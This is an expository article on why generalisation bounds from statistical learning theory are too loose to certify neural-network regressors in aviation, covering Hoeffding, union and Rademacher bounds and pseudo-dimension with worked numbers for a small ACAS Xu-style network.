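# Why generalisation bounds computed from training data are too loose to certify a neural regressor

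## Risk, empirical risk and the generalisation gap of a regressor

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what one can conclude from a finite sample about cases outside it. Engineers who want to put a neural network into an aircraft can compute its average error on the training data, but safety depends on its error in service, which nobody can observe beforehand. They could use a generalisation bound to work out what a small training error implies about the error in service.

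A bound answers that question in principle, but the classical bounds tend to be too large to help with neural networks. In their lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues describe the standard bound as uninformative in many practical deep-learning settings. To explain why, we first need to distinguish several quantities that often go by the same name.

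### Regressors and their losses

A regressor is a model that outputs a number, such as a distance or a remaining lifetime, whereas a classifier outputs a category. In aviation, for example, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing aid in which one network estimates, from an image, six numbers in pixels and degrees that locate the runway in that image. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained networks to reproduce a very large table of scores for the turns an unmanned aircraft might make to avoid another aircraft.

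A loss function assigns a penalty to a prediction ŷ given the correct value y. The absolute loss is |ŷ − y|. The squared loss is (ŷ − y)², which weighs large errors more heavily: an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and an error of 2 gives a loss of 4. The clipped squared loss is min{(ŷ − y)², 1}, so errors of 2 and 200 both give a loss of 1. This removes the distinction between errors larger than 1, so it only makes sense if an error of 1 is already unacceptable in the units used. Clipping helps mathematically because, without an upper limit on the loss, one rare input with an enormous loss can dominate the average, and a finite sample may easily miss that input. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, therefore assumes a bounded loss before stating the bounds for regression.

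The choice of loss also affects whether a small average loss means that the regressor performs its task well. In the collision-avoidance system, the aircraft follows whichever of five advisories has the best score, and the best two scores are often close, so a slight numerical error can reverse their order. With plain squared error, Julian and colleagues obtained a network that matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, since these errors could change the advisory, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

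An architecture fixes a network's layout but not its weights. The model family, or hypothesis class, is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its weights vary. Training picks one of these functions by adjusting the weights until the average loss on the training set is small. Developers usually also keep a validation set, which they use to compare candidate networks and decide when to stop. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this cycle needs careful control, because a validation set that developers consult often enough becomes a training set itself. Held-out data, which many authors call the test set, are data used neither to train the model nor to select it.

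### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

Let P be the probability distribution of operational inputs together with their correct outputs, and let (X, Y) be a random pair from P. The risk of a model f is its average loss over that distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The empirical risk is the average loss on a finite sample of n examples, here the training set unless the text names another:

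R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk, R(f) − R̂(f). A positive gap means that the model does worse in use than on the sample. Balduzzi and colleagues call R(f) the "out-of-sample error" and R̂(f) the "in-sample error", while other authors call R(f) the "population risk". Usage of "gap" also varies. Balduzzi and colleagues apply it to both training and test samples, so its meaning depends on which sample an author is using.

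As a toy example, suppose a regressor estimates the distance to a runway from a camera image. It operates in clear air, haze and dusk, each a third of the time, and its loss depends only on the condition. The family has three members, A, B and C, and the training set consists of two images, one in clear air and one in haze.

| Regressor | Loss, clear | Loss, haze | Loss, dusk | Risk | Empirical risk | Gap |
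|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Minimising the empirical risk selects A, which has zero training error. In use, A's average loss is 0.2, twice that of B. The training set cannot reveal this because it contains no images taken at dusk. B and C have the same training error, although C's risk is four times B's. In a real project the dusk, risk and gap columns would be blank, and the engineer would have to reason about them from the remaining columns.

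### Three different gaps

The generalisation gap of regressor A on this sample is 0.2, and this is the gap that matters for an aircraft that will carry the model. Two other numbers are also often called the generalisation gap.

The expected gap is the average gap over all the training sets that chance might have produced, with the model retrained on each. The probability that neither of two random images shows dusk is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and in that case training picks A, which has a gap of 0.2. If at least one image shows dusk, training picks B, and the gap is zero. The expected gap is therefore 4/9 × 0.2, or about 0.09. This figure describes the training procedure across possible training sets, and it is less than half the gap of the regressor that the engineer has. Gerchinovitz and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between the risk of a classifier given its training data and the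 expected risk, which averages over all possible training data.

The other is the largest gap in the family. On this training set it is 0.3 and belongs to C, a regressor that training did not choose. The lecture chapter *Generalization*, from a 2024 course on the theory of neural networks, uses the two-sided version, the supremum (least upper bound) of |R(f) − R̂(f)| over the family. Theorists call the classical bounds on this quantity uniform bounds because they hold for every model in the family at once. A limit on the largest gap therefore covers A, but it can't be lower than C's gap of 0.3, even though A's own gap is 0.2. That difference is modest, but this family has only three members, and the difference can be larger in a bigger family.

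### How to read "with probability at least 1 − δ"

No theorem can rule out an unlucky sample, so generalisation bounds come with a confidence parameter δ (delta). Write f̂ for the model that training produces from a random sample S. The typical statement is

Probability over S of [ R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the figure that the bound supplies. The only random object in it is the sample. In the toy case the claim "the gap of the trained regressor is at most 0.1" is true for five ninths of all possible training sets, so it holds with δ = 4/9. This does not mean that the regressor behaves well on five flights out of nine. An engineer who happened to collect one clear image and one hazy one has regressor A, and A's gap is 0.2 on every day of the year and in every aircraft of the fleet. Balduzzi and colleagues describe δ as the probability of sampling a "bad" dataset. Gerchinovitz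 and colleagues speak of a bet: the user sees a single sample and bets that it is not one of the problematic ones.

People who are used to failure rates easily misread a small δ, and the arithmetic shows how far off they can be. For a single model that someone fixed before looking at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 0.016. With δ = 0.000000001 it is about 0.033. Tightening the confidence by a factor of ten million merely doubles the width, because δ enters through a logarithm. A δ of one in a billion is therefore cheap, and it has nothing to do with a failure rate of one in a billion per flight or per hour. The average loss could still exceed the measured one by 0.033, and on some inputs the loss could be at its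 ceiling. (Nor does the formula apply as it stands to a trained network and its own training set, since training chose the network after looking at the data.)

### The sampling assumption

Everything so far assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from one distribution and that the operational inputs come from that same distribution. Gerchinovitz and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly and call them strong.

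A second example adds as much information as the first only if the two are independent, and neighbouring video frames are not, because they look so alike. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the errors of their runway network stay correlated during an approach and found roughly three seconds for most of the estimated parameters. They also calculated that collecting a million images at six frames per second would take about 46 hours of flight. At that rate three seconds is 18 frames, so the million images contain only about 55,000 that are three seconds apart. A bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Hoeffding's does, would be about four times wider with the smaller count. Even 55,000 may overstate the number of independent images, because images from a single approach also share the runway, the weather and the camera.

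The requirement of a common distribution is harder to check, and data collection tends to undermine it. The landing project had few images from approaches that were both steep and well off the centreline, because such approaches are dangerous to fly. If an aircraft in service gets into that position more often than the test pilots did, the average R(f), taken under the training distribution, gives these approaches too little weight.

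Collision avoidance also strains the assumption of random sampling. The training data of Julian and colleagues were the 120 million points of a seven-dimensional grid, with a score for every advisory at each point, rather than a random sample. An average over the whole grid involves no sampling error, but real encounters fall between the grid points, and the grid does not reflect that some kinds are far more frequent than others. Later researchers had no access to this table of scores. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) instead drew random inputs and took the original network's scores as the correct answers. Independent draws of that kind would satisfy a generalisation theorem, but the risk it bounds would be an average over the inputs the experimenters chose to sample, and would measure disagreement with an older network.

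### A small gap with a large error

The gap measures how well the sample predicts performance in use, not the performance itself. Before turning to neural networks, Julian and colleagues considered a linear model for the score table. Its root mean squared error was 17.9, about the standard deviation of the table's values, so the model did no better than always predicting the mean. If the 120 million grid points had been independent draws, a model with so few parameters would have had a gap close to zero. Its training error would have closely matched its error in use, and both would have been large. The large neural network they trained instead had a root mean squared error of 0.923.

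A usable claim therefore bounds R(f) by R̂(f) plus the limit on the gap, and this sum has to be small. Even then, the claim is about an average. With a loss clipped at 1, a risk of 0.01 could mean a loss of 0.01 on every input, or the maximum loss on one input in a hundred and none on the rest. The developers of the collision-avoidance networks had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered this insufficient to prove the absence of faulty behaviour. Their method searches a whole region for a violating input, and for one network it found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the table.

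### The running example

The running example for calculating the bounds is a small network with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units each and one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The loss is the clipped squared error.

The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, 300 parameters in all. Each of the next five hidden layers has 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 2,550. The output has 50 weights and one bias, which makes 51. The total is

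300 + 5 × 2,550 + 51 = 13,101

That is tiny by current AI standards, but networks of this size do appear in published aircraft research. Katz and colleagues analysed 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives their layout as five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of fifty neurons and five outputs. With five outputs instead of one, the parameter count rises to 13,305. The small networks of Julian and colleagues had 45 units per hidden layer and about 11,000 parameters. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the early system fails when the analysis includes the motion of the aircraft that the networks steer.

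The clipped loss lies between 0 and 1, so we know without any data that the risk of every network in the family does too. An upper bound of 1 or more on the risk is therefore vacuous, because it holds for any of these networks, whether trained or with random weights.

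## Why a bound from training data must cover every model in the family

The easiest regressor to certify is one whose weights somebody fixed before the data existed. Suppose that an engineer receives the running example with its weights already set and only then collects n independent examples. The losses on those examples are independent draws of one random quantity, and the expected value of each is exactly R(f). The empirical risk is their average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. An engineer who worries only that the risk exceeds the empirical risk can use the one-sided form, which lacks the factor of 2 in the two-sided version:

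Probability over S of [ R(f) − R̂(f) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A gap of at most 0.01 with δ = 0.001 requires ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,539 examples, or 38,005 for the two-sided version.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a network a million times larger would need the same 34,539 examples. The number of examples does depend on the range of the loss. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the inequality for losses in any interval from a to b, where the exponent becomes −2nε²/(b − a)². If the engineer clipped the loss at 10 instead of 1, the same gap would take 100 times as many examples.

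### How selection breaks the calculation

A trained network f̂ depends on all n training examples, so its losses ℓ(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ) on those examples depend on one another. They also tend to be lower than the loss on new data, because training looked for weights that make them low. The expected gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on new data is zero for a model fixed before the training data were drawn, but it was about 0.09 in the earlier example with three regressors and two images.

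The effect can be much larger when there are many models to choose from. Suppose that each of 1,024 regressors misses a required tolerance on half of all operational inputs, independently of the others, and count a miss as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0. On ten test points, each regressor has a (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 chance of scoring ten hits, or about 0.1%. The chance that none of them scores ten hits is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that at least one regressor hits all ten, and an engineer who picks it gets a model with an empirical risk of 0 but a risk of 0.5. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, makes the same point with 1,000 fair coins tossed ten times each, where at least one coin is quite likely to land heads every time.

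If the family is large enough, more data may not remove the problem. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a classifier for numbers between 0 and 1, where the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above. The classifier stores every training example, returns the stored label for those inputs, and returns +1 for all others. Its training error is zero however many examples it stores, yet it is wrong on half of all new inputs. A regressor could likewise store the correct numbers and output something absurd everywhere else. Its empirical risk would be 0 and its risk 1, the largest gap possible. Hoeffding's inequality does not rule this out, because it holds for a lookup table fixed before the sample is drawn, and this one is built from the sample.

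### The union bound

The usual repair is to allow for every model that training might have selected. Let the family contain K models, f₁ to f_K, all fixed before the data. For each of them, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The union bound is the elementary rule that the probability of "A or B" is at most the probability of A plus the probability of B. Applied to all K models, it gives

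Probability over S of [ at least one model has a gap above ε ] ≤ K · exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving again,

n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

If no model in the family has a gap above ε, then neither does the selected model, however it was chosen. The bound needs an extra term, ln K, to cover all K models.

Covering every model in a short list requires only modestly more examples. The lecture chapter *Generalization* describes someone who generates 100 networks with random weights and keeps the one that fits the data best, without training any of them. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 as before, that person needs 57,565 examples instead of the 34,539 needed for a single network. The same figure applies to developers who compare 100 finished candidates on a validation set, provided all 100 existed before anyone looked at the validation data. For 1,024 models, the figure is 69,197,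 about twice as many as for one.

The union bound is somewhat loose because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two models ever failed on the same sample. In the example with ten test points, it gives 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1, when the true probability is 63%. Networks with the same architecture often behave alike, so their failures overlap far more than those of independent coins. But when the list of models is short, extra test points easily make up for this looseness. With 20 test points instead of ten, the union bound limits the chance that any regressor falsely appears perfect to about 0.1%.

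### Counting the weight settings of the running example

Training can return any setting of the weights, but the number of settings is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the "discretization trick". With d weights of 64 bits each, the family has at most 2^(64d) members.

If the running example uses 32-bit weights, it has 13,101 × 32 = 419,232 bits, and K = 2^419,232. The natural logarithm of K is 419,232 × 0.6931, or about 290,589. The number of examples needed is then

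n = (290,589 + 6.9) / 0.0002 ≈ 1.45 billion

The table repeats the calculation for smaller families, with δ = 0.001 throughout. The last column gives the gap that a million independent examples would guarantee, found by solving the same formula for the gap.

| Family | ln K | Examples for a gap of 0.01 | Gap with a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 0 | 34,539 | 0.002 |
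| 1,024 models fixed in advance | 6.9 | 69,197 | 0.003 |
| Running example, 1-bit weights | 9,081 | 45 million | 0.07 |
| Running example, 8-bit weights | 72,647 | 363 million | 0.19 |
| Running example, 32-bit weights | 290,589 | 1.45 billion | 0.38 |

At a gap of 0.01, each bit of storage requires 3,466 examples, and each 32-bit weight requires about 111,000. The confidence parameter accounts for only 34,539 of the 1.45 billion. With fewer than about 145,000 examples, the guaranteed gap for 32-bit weights exceeds 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The errors of the runway network in the previous section stay correlated for roughly three seconds. A recorder that stored one example every three seconds would need 138 years to collect 1.45 billion.

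Coarser weights reduce the figure only if the engineer actually changes the network. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of lecture notes on deep learning, describes replacing the trained network with one whose weights are 8-bit integers and checking that the new network still does almost as well on the training set. The bound then applies to the 8-bit network, so the aircraft must fly with that one. The engineer must also fix the list of permitted weight values in advance, or else include the possible choices of list in the count. Even with 8-bit weights, the bound requires 363 million examples, which is a lot for a network with 13,101 parameters. Restricting every weight to two values would still require 45 million, and might well ruin the network.

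The count also includes many duplicates. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the bit pattern but not the function the network computes. The units in each of the six 50-unit layers can be ordered in 50! ways. Removing these duplicates would lower ln K by about 891, only 0.3% of the total for 32-bit weights.

### Families with infinitely many members

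The weight count changes fourfold between 32-bit and 8-bit storage, even if the two networks compute nearly the same function, so it reflects the storage format as much as what the family can do. If we treat the weights as real numbers, as most of the theory does, K is infinite and the union bound gives no limit. Theorists need a count that depends on how differently the models can behave on data.

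The obstacle is R(f), which depends on the behaviour of f on every possible input. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded this branch of the theory, removed it by a method known as symmetrisation. They imagined a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, the "ghost sample", which nobody has to collect. Write R̂′(f) for the average loss on it. If two independent samples give similar averages for every model, those averages are probably close to the risk as well. Their lemma, as *Statistical Learning Theory* presents it, is that for nε² ≥ 2

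Probability of [ largest |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2 · Probability of [ largest |R̂(f) − R̂′(f)| > ε/2 ]

where "largest" means the supremum over the family. The right-hand side involves only the 2n points of the two samples, so two models that agree on those points count as one.

For yes-or-no classifiers, this makes the family finite, since 2n points allow at most 2^(2n) patterns of answers. But the logarithm of 2^(2n) grows in proportion to n, which cancels the benefit of a larger sample, so the bound shrinks only if the family produces far fewer than 2^(2n) patterns. Regressors are harder still because their outputs are real numbers, so even two points allow infinitely many combinations.

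#### Covering numbers

The solution for regressors is to count models only up to a tolerance. A cover is a finite set of models such that every member of the family lies close to one of them, and the covering number is the size of the smallest such set. One applies the union bound to the cover, then adds the error from replacing each model with its neighbour in the cover. If the losses of f and its neighbour g never differ by more than γ, then R(f) is at most R(g) + γ and R̂(f) is at least R̂(g) − γ, so the gap of f exceeds that of g by at most 2γ.

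One simple way to build a cover, also used in *Basics of generalization theory*, starts from the weights. We treat the k weights as a point in k-dimensional space and assume it lies within distance 1 of the origin. Within this region, we choose points one at a time, each more than ρ away from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every permitted setting of the weights is then within ρ of a chosen point. Balls of radius ρ/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ρ/2. Since volume grows as the k-th power of the radius, the number of chosen points is at most (1 + 2/ρ)^k. The logarithm of this number, k · ln(1 + 2/ρ), replaces ln K.

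With ρ = 0.01, each weight contributes 5.3 to the logarithm, compared with 5.5 for an 8-bit weight. The running example would need about 347 million examples to bring the statistical part of the bound down to 0.01, and 2γ is added to that. The assumption that the weights lie within distance 1 of the origin is also severe, because it requires the 13,101 weights to have a typical size below 0.009. Allowing a distance of 10 raises the number of examples needed to about 498 million. The cover replaces the number of bits used to store each weight with a meaningful tolerance, but the result is still roughly the number of weights times a logarithm. Counting distinguishable outputs instead of distinguishable weights can give a tighter bound, and the pseudo-dimension, a measure of capacity for real-valued families, limits that count.

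#### Rademacher complexity

Another approach skips the counting and measures how well the family can follow random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training examples and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the model whose losses follow the coins most closely, with high losses on the heads and low losses on the tails. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over all coin tosses and samples:

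Rad = E[ supremum over f of (1/n) · (σ₁ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + σₙℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)) ]

The coins come from symmetrisation. Exchanging a training example with its ghost counterpart leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one may as well let a coin decide which of the two goes into which sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family then satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ 2 · Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

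If the family has only one member, heads and tails cancel on average, so Rad is zero and the formula gives the same 34,539 examples as the fixed-model calculation. If the family is so flexible that some member has a loss of 1 on every head and 0 on every tail, Rad is 1/2, because half the coins show heads on average. Twice that is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Large networks can come close to this second case. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that practical deep networks easily fit random data.

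Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the data, unlike a count of weights, and *Statistical Learning Theory* reports that it usually gives much sharper bounds than the older measures. For real-valued families, *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (2026) names Rademacher complexity and the fat-shattering dimension as the two quantities that govern whether all the gaps shrink together. The fat-shattering dimension measures how many points a family can push up or down independently by at least a given margin. Each of these approaches still takes a supremum over the family, so each bounds the gap of the worst member.

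### The order of "for every"

The difference between the fixed-model bound and the uniform bound lies in the position of two words. Hoeffding's inequality supports the statement

For every f: Probability over S of [ R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

whereas a uniform bound is the statement

Probability over S of [ for every f: R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

A bound for a fixed model may fail on a set of samples with probability δ, and this set can differ from model to model. Gerchinovitz and colleagues point out that for K models these sets may have a combined probability of up to Kδ. A uniform bound allows only one such set for the whole family. With the 1,024 regressors and ten test points, each regressor avoids a falsely perfect score on 99.9% of samples, but all 1,024 avoid one on only 37%.

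A certifier needs a bound on the gap of the trained model f̂, which changes with the sample. A uniform bound provides this because it covers every model in the family at once, but a bound for a model fixed in advance does not. Without assumptions about how training selects a model, nothing weaker than a uniform bound is enough, because the theorem must hold for every selection rule. One such rule picks the model with the largest gap for each sample. Nobody could carry it out, because that requires knowing the risks, but the theorem must still cover it. The selected model's gap is then the largest in the family, so bounding it also bounds the gap of every other model.

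Because the bound covers every model in the family, it still holds if the optimiser stops early or gets stuck, or if the developers restart training fifty times and keep the network they like best. They could also try ten architectures of the same size by treating all ten together as the family, which adds ln 10 to ln K and requires about 11,500 more examples. The guarantee usually covers every distribution as well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the required sample size depends only on the family, so the engineer needs to know only that the examples are independent draws from the distribution.

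Because it covers every model in the family, the bound does not depend on which one training selected. With a million examples and 32-bit weights, the guaranteed gap is 0.38 whether the network was carefully trained, has random weights, or was built to memorise the training set.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A trained model can have a small gap even when other models in the family have large ones. In the earlier example with three runway regressors, regressor C had the largest gap, 0.3, but its loss was never lower than B's under any condition. Minimising the training error would therefore never select C, so deleting it from the family would not affect any trained regressor. The largest remaining gap on that training set would be A's, which is 0.2. In practice, the engineer doesn't know enough about the losses to justify such a deletion.

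A condition that is necessary for learnability may still not explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out. This limits the support for uniform bounds from a well-known result in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues describe learnability as equivalent to uniform convergence (the shrinking of all the gaps together) in supervised classification and regression. Learnability requires a method that comes close to the best model in the family for every possible distribution, whereas an engineer has one training method and one distribution of operational inputs.

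Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, went further and excluded every model that training would never select. They constructed a simple linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and a very large number of noise coordinates. Training fits the informative part correctly, but it also adds the noise of every training example to the weights. This accumulated noise has almost no effect on a new input, because the new noise is unrelated to the old, so the classifier is nearly always right. Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set produces a set that is exactly as probable as the original, since the noise is symmetric around zero, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong.

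The classifier therefore has a risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on a sample that could just as easily have occurred. A uniform bound can exclude only one collection of unlucky samples for the whole family, and that collection is too small to contain the reversed set of every classifier. So the bound stays close to 1, even if every classifier in the family is good. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in experiments on a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units.

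Nagarajan and Kolter's argument is limited for certification because it concerns two-sided bounds, and its misleading sample makes the classifier look worse than it is, whereas a certifier fears that a model looks better than it is. They acknowledge that a truly one-sided uniform bound would escape the argument, but add that existing techniques do not readily provide one. The one-sided union bound above does not really escape it, because the two-sided version only adds ln 2 to the numerator, so the two bounds are almost equally large. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are also classifiers with far more weights than training examples. They prove that a uniform bound can fail completely for a model that generalises well, but they do not show how much of the 0.38 for the running example is avoidable.

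An engineer who wants a smaller figure has to give up some of the generality. One option is to use a theorem that takes account of the trained weights or the training method. A simpler option is to use data that played no part in training or selection. The trained network is a fixed model with respect to those data, so 34,539 examples are enough again.

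## Pseudo-dimension and the bound it gives for ReLU networks

If we treat the weights of the running example as real numbers, we have to count the different ways the networks can behave on a finite set of points to get a bound. The pseudo-dimension, which David Pollard introduced in the 1980s, is a whole number that limits how varied that behaviour can be. A standard theorem converts its value for ReLU networks into a required number of training examples.

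### Shattering points with a regressor

Pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension, which is defined for families of yes-or-no classifiers. A family shatters a set of n points if each of the 2^n possible labellings is produced by some classifier in the family. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For n ≥ d points, the family produces at most (en/d)^d labellings, where e ≈ 2.718, and this bound grows much more slowly than 2^n. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, it is about 2^81, compared with 2^1,000 possible labellings.

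For a regressor, each point also needs a threshold. In *Neural Network Learning*, Anthony and Bartlett (1999) say that a family of functions pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for each of the 2^m patterns of "above" and "not above", some f in the family has f(xᵢ) > rᵢ at exactly the points marked "above". The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the family pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The thresholds can be any real numbers, but they must be the same for all 2^m patterns.

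The constant functions f(x) = c have pseudo-dimension 1. They pseudo-shatter one point with threshold 0, since c = 1 lies above it and c = −1 does not. They cannot pseudo-shatter two points. If the points are labelled so that their thresholds satisfy r₁ ≤ r₂, the pattern "not above at x₁, above at x₂" requires c ≤ r₁ and c > r₂, which is impossible.

Straight lines f(x) = ax + b can do more. With the points x = 0 and x = 1 and both thresholds at 0, four lines produce the four patterns:

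| Line | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | 1 | 1 | above, above |
| f(x) = 1 − 2x | 1 | −1 | above, not above |
| f(x) = 2x − 1 | −1 | 1 | not above, above |
| f(x) = −1 | −1 | −1 | not above, not above |

Straight lines cannot produce every above/below pattern at three points, whatever the thresholds. Let x₁ < x₂ < x₃ have thresholds r₁, r₂ and r₃, and let g be the line with g(x₁) = r₁ and g(x₃) = r₃. If r₂ ≥ g(x₂), no line can exceed the threshold at x₂ only, because a line that is at or below g at x₁ and x₃ is also at or below g at x₂. If r₂ < g(x₂), no line can exceed the thresholds at x₁ and x₃ only, because a line above g at both points is also above g at x₂. The pseudo-dimension of straight lines is therefore 2.

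Both results equal the number of adjustable coefficients. The same holds whenever the functions form a vector space, meaning that sums and multiples of functions in the family also belong to it. Anthony and Bartlett prove that the pseudo-dimension of such a family is the dimension of the space. A linear model with five inputs and a constant term has pseudo-dimension 6, and polynomials of degree at most two in five inputs have pseudo-dimension 21.

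### Parameter count, VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension

A neural network's pseudo-dimension can be much smaller or much larger than its parameter count. If we removed the ReLU from every unit of the running example, the network would still have 13,101 parameters but could compute only linear functions of its five inputs, so its pseudo-dimension would be 6. The functions sin(ax) have an infinite pseudo-dimension with only one parameter, because when a is large the curve can oscillate fast enough to match any pattern on suitably chosen points.

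The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no functions, so a regressor must first be turned into a classifier by fixing a threshold, usually zero. The VC dimension of the resulting classifiers never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, since the pseudo-dimension allows zero as a threshold, but it can be much smaller. For example, the functions exp(ax + b) are always positive, so with a threshold of zero they all classify every input the same way and their VC dimension is 0. Their pseudo-dimension is 2, the same as for straight lines.

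Treating the threshold as an extra input lets us express the pseudo-dimension as a VC dimension. For each regressor f, define a classifier that takes a pair (x, t) and outputs 1 if f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. These classifiers shatter the pairs (x₁, r₁), …, (xₘ, rₘ) exactly when the regressors pseudo-shatter x₁, …, xₘ with thresholds r₁, …, rₘ, so the VC dimension of the classifiers equals the pseudo-dimension of the regressors. Anthony and Bartlett build the classifier as a network by adding an input for t and a final unit that subtracts t from the original output and outputs the sign. If that unit's two parameters are also trainable, the family becomes slightly larger, and its VC dimension is an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension of the original network.

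The pseudo-dimension does not depend on how far above or below a threshold a function passes, so a difference of a billionth counts as much as a difference of 1. The fat-shattering dimension requires each function to pass at least a margin γ above or below the threshold. It never exceeds the pseudo-dimension and rises towards it as γ shrinks. The two can differ greatly, as they do for the class of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose rises and falls add up to at most V. Anthony and Bartlett show that the fat-shattering dimension of this class is V/(2γ), rounded down, plus 1. With V = 1 it is 6 at a margin of 0.1 and 51 at 0.01, while the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

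Requiring a margin does not lower the dimension of the network in the running example if its weights are unrestricted. Doubling the output layer's weights and bias doubles the network's output, so a large enough multiple raises any difference, however small, to γ. Anthony and Bartlett prove that the fat-shattering dimension equals the pseudo-dimension at every margin for any family that permits such scaling.

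### From pseudo-dimension to a limit on the gap

The theorem for regression turns an average loss into yes-or-no questions about whether each example's loss exceeds a threshold t. For a loss between 0 and M, the average equals the area under the curve of the share of examples with a loss above t, as t goes from 0 to M. For two examples with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the share is 1 until t reaches 0.2 and 0.5 from there until 0.6, so the area is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is the average. If the share of losses above t in the sample is close to the probability under the operational distribution for every t, then the empirical risk is close to the risk. A bound for classifiers therefore also applies to regressors when multiplied by M.

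Mohri states the result as follows. Let d be the pseudo-dimension of the loss family, which contains the function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for every f in the model family. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every f in the model family satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M · √( 2d · ln(en/d) / n ) + M · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The last term is the one from Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance. The middle term is needed because the bound must hold for every model in the family. It contains the logarithm of (en/d)^d, the maximum number of labellings, in place of the union bound's ln K. This logarithm grows much more slowly than n, so the bound approaches zero as the sample grows, even if the family is infinite.

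#### Whose pseudo-dimension is d?

The d in this theorem belongs to the losses, whereas published results on neural networks usually concern the outputs. The constant functions show that the two can differ. Take the clipped squared loss, two examples with correct values 0 and 0.75, and a loss threshold of 0.25 for each. The loss exceeds 0.25 when the prediction c is more than 0.5 away from the correct value. The predictions 0, 0.4, 1 and 5 then produce the four patterns:

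| Prediction c | Loss above 0.25 on the first example | Loss above 0.25 on the second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes |

The losses of the constant functions shatter two examples, although the functions themselves shatter only one. A loss can be large because the prediction is too high or too low, so each example has two thresholds for the output instead of one. Shattering three examples would require eight patterns, but the three intervals of acceptable predictions divide the line into at most seven pieces, so the loss family has pseudo-dimension 2.

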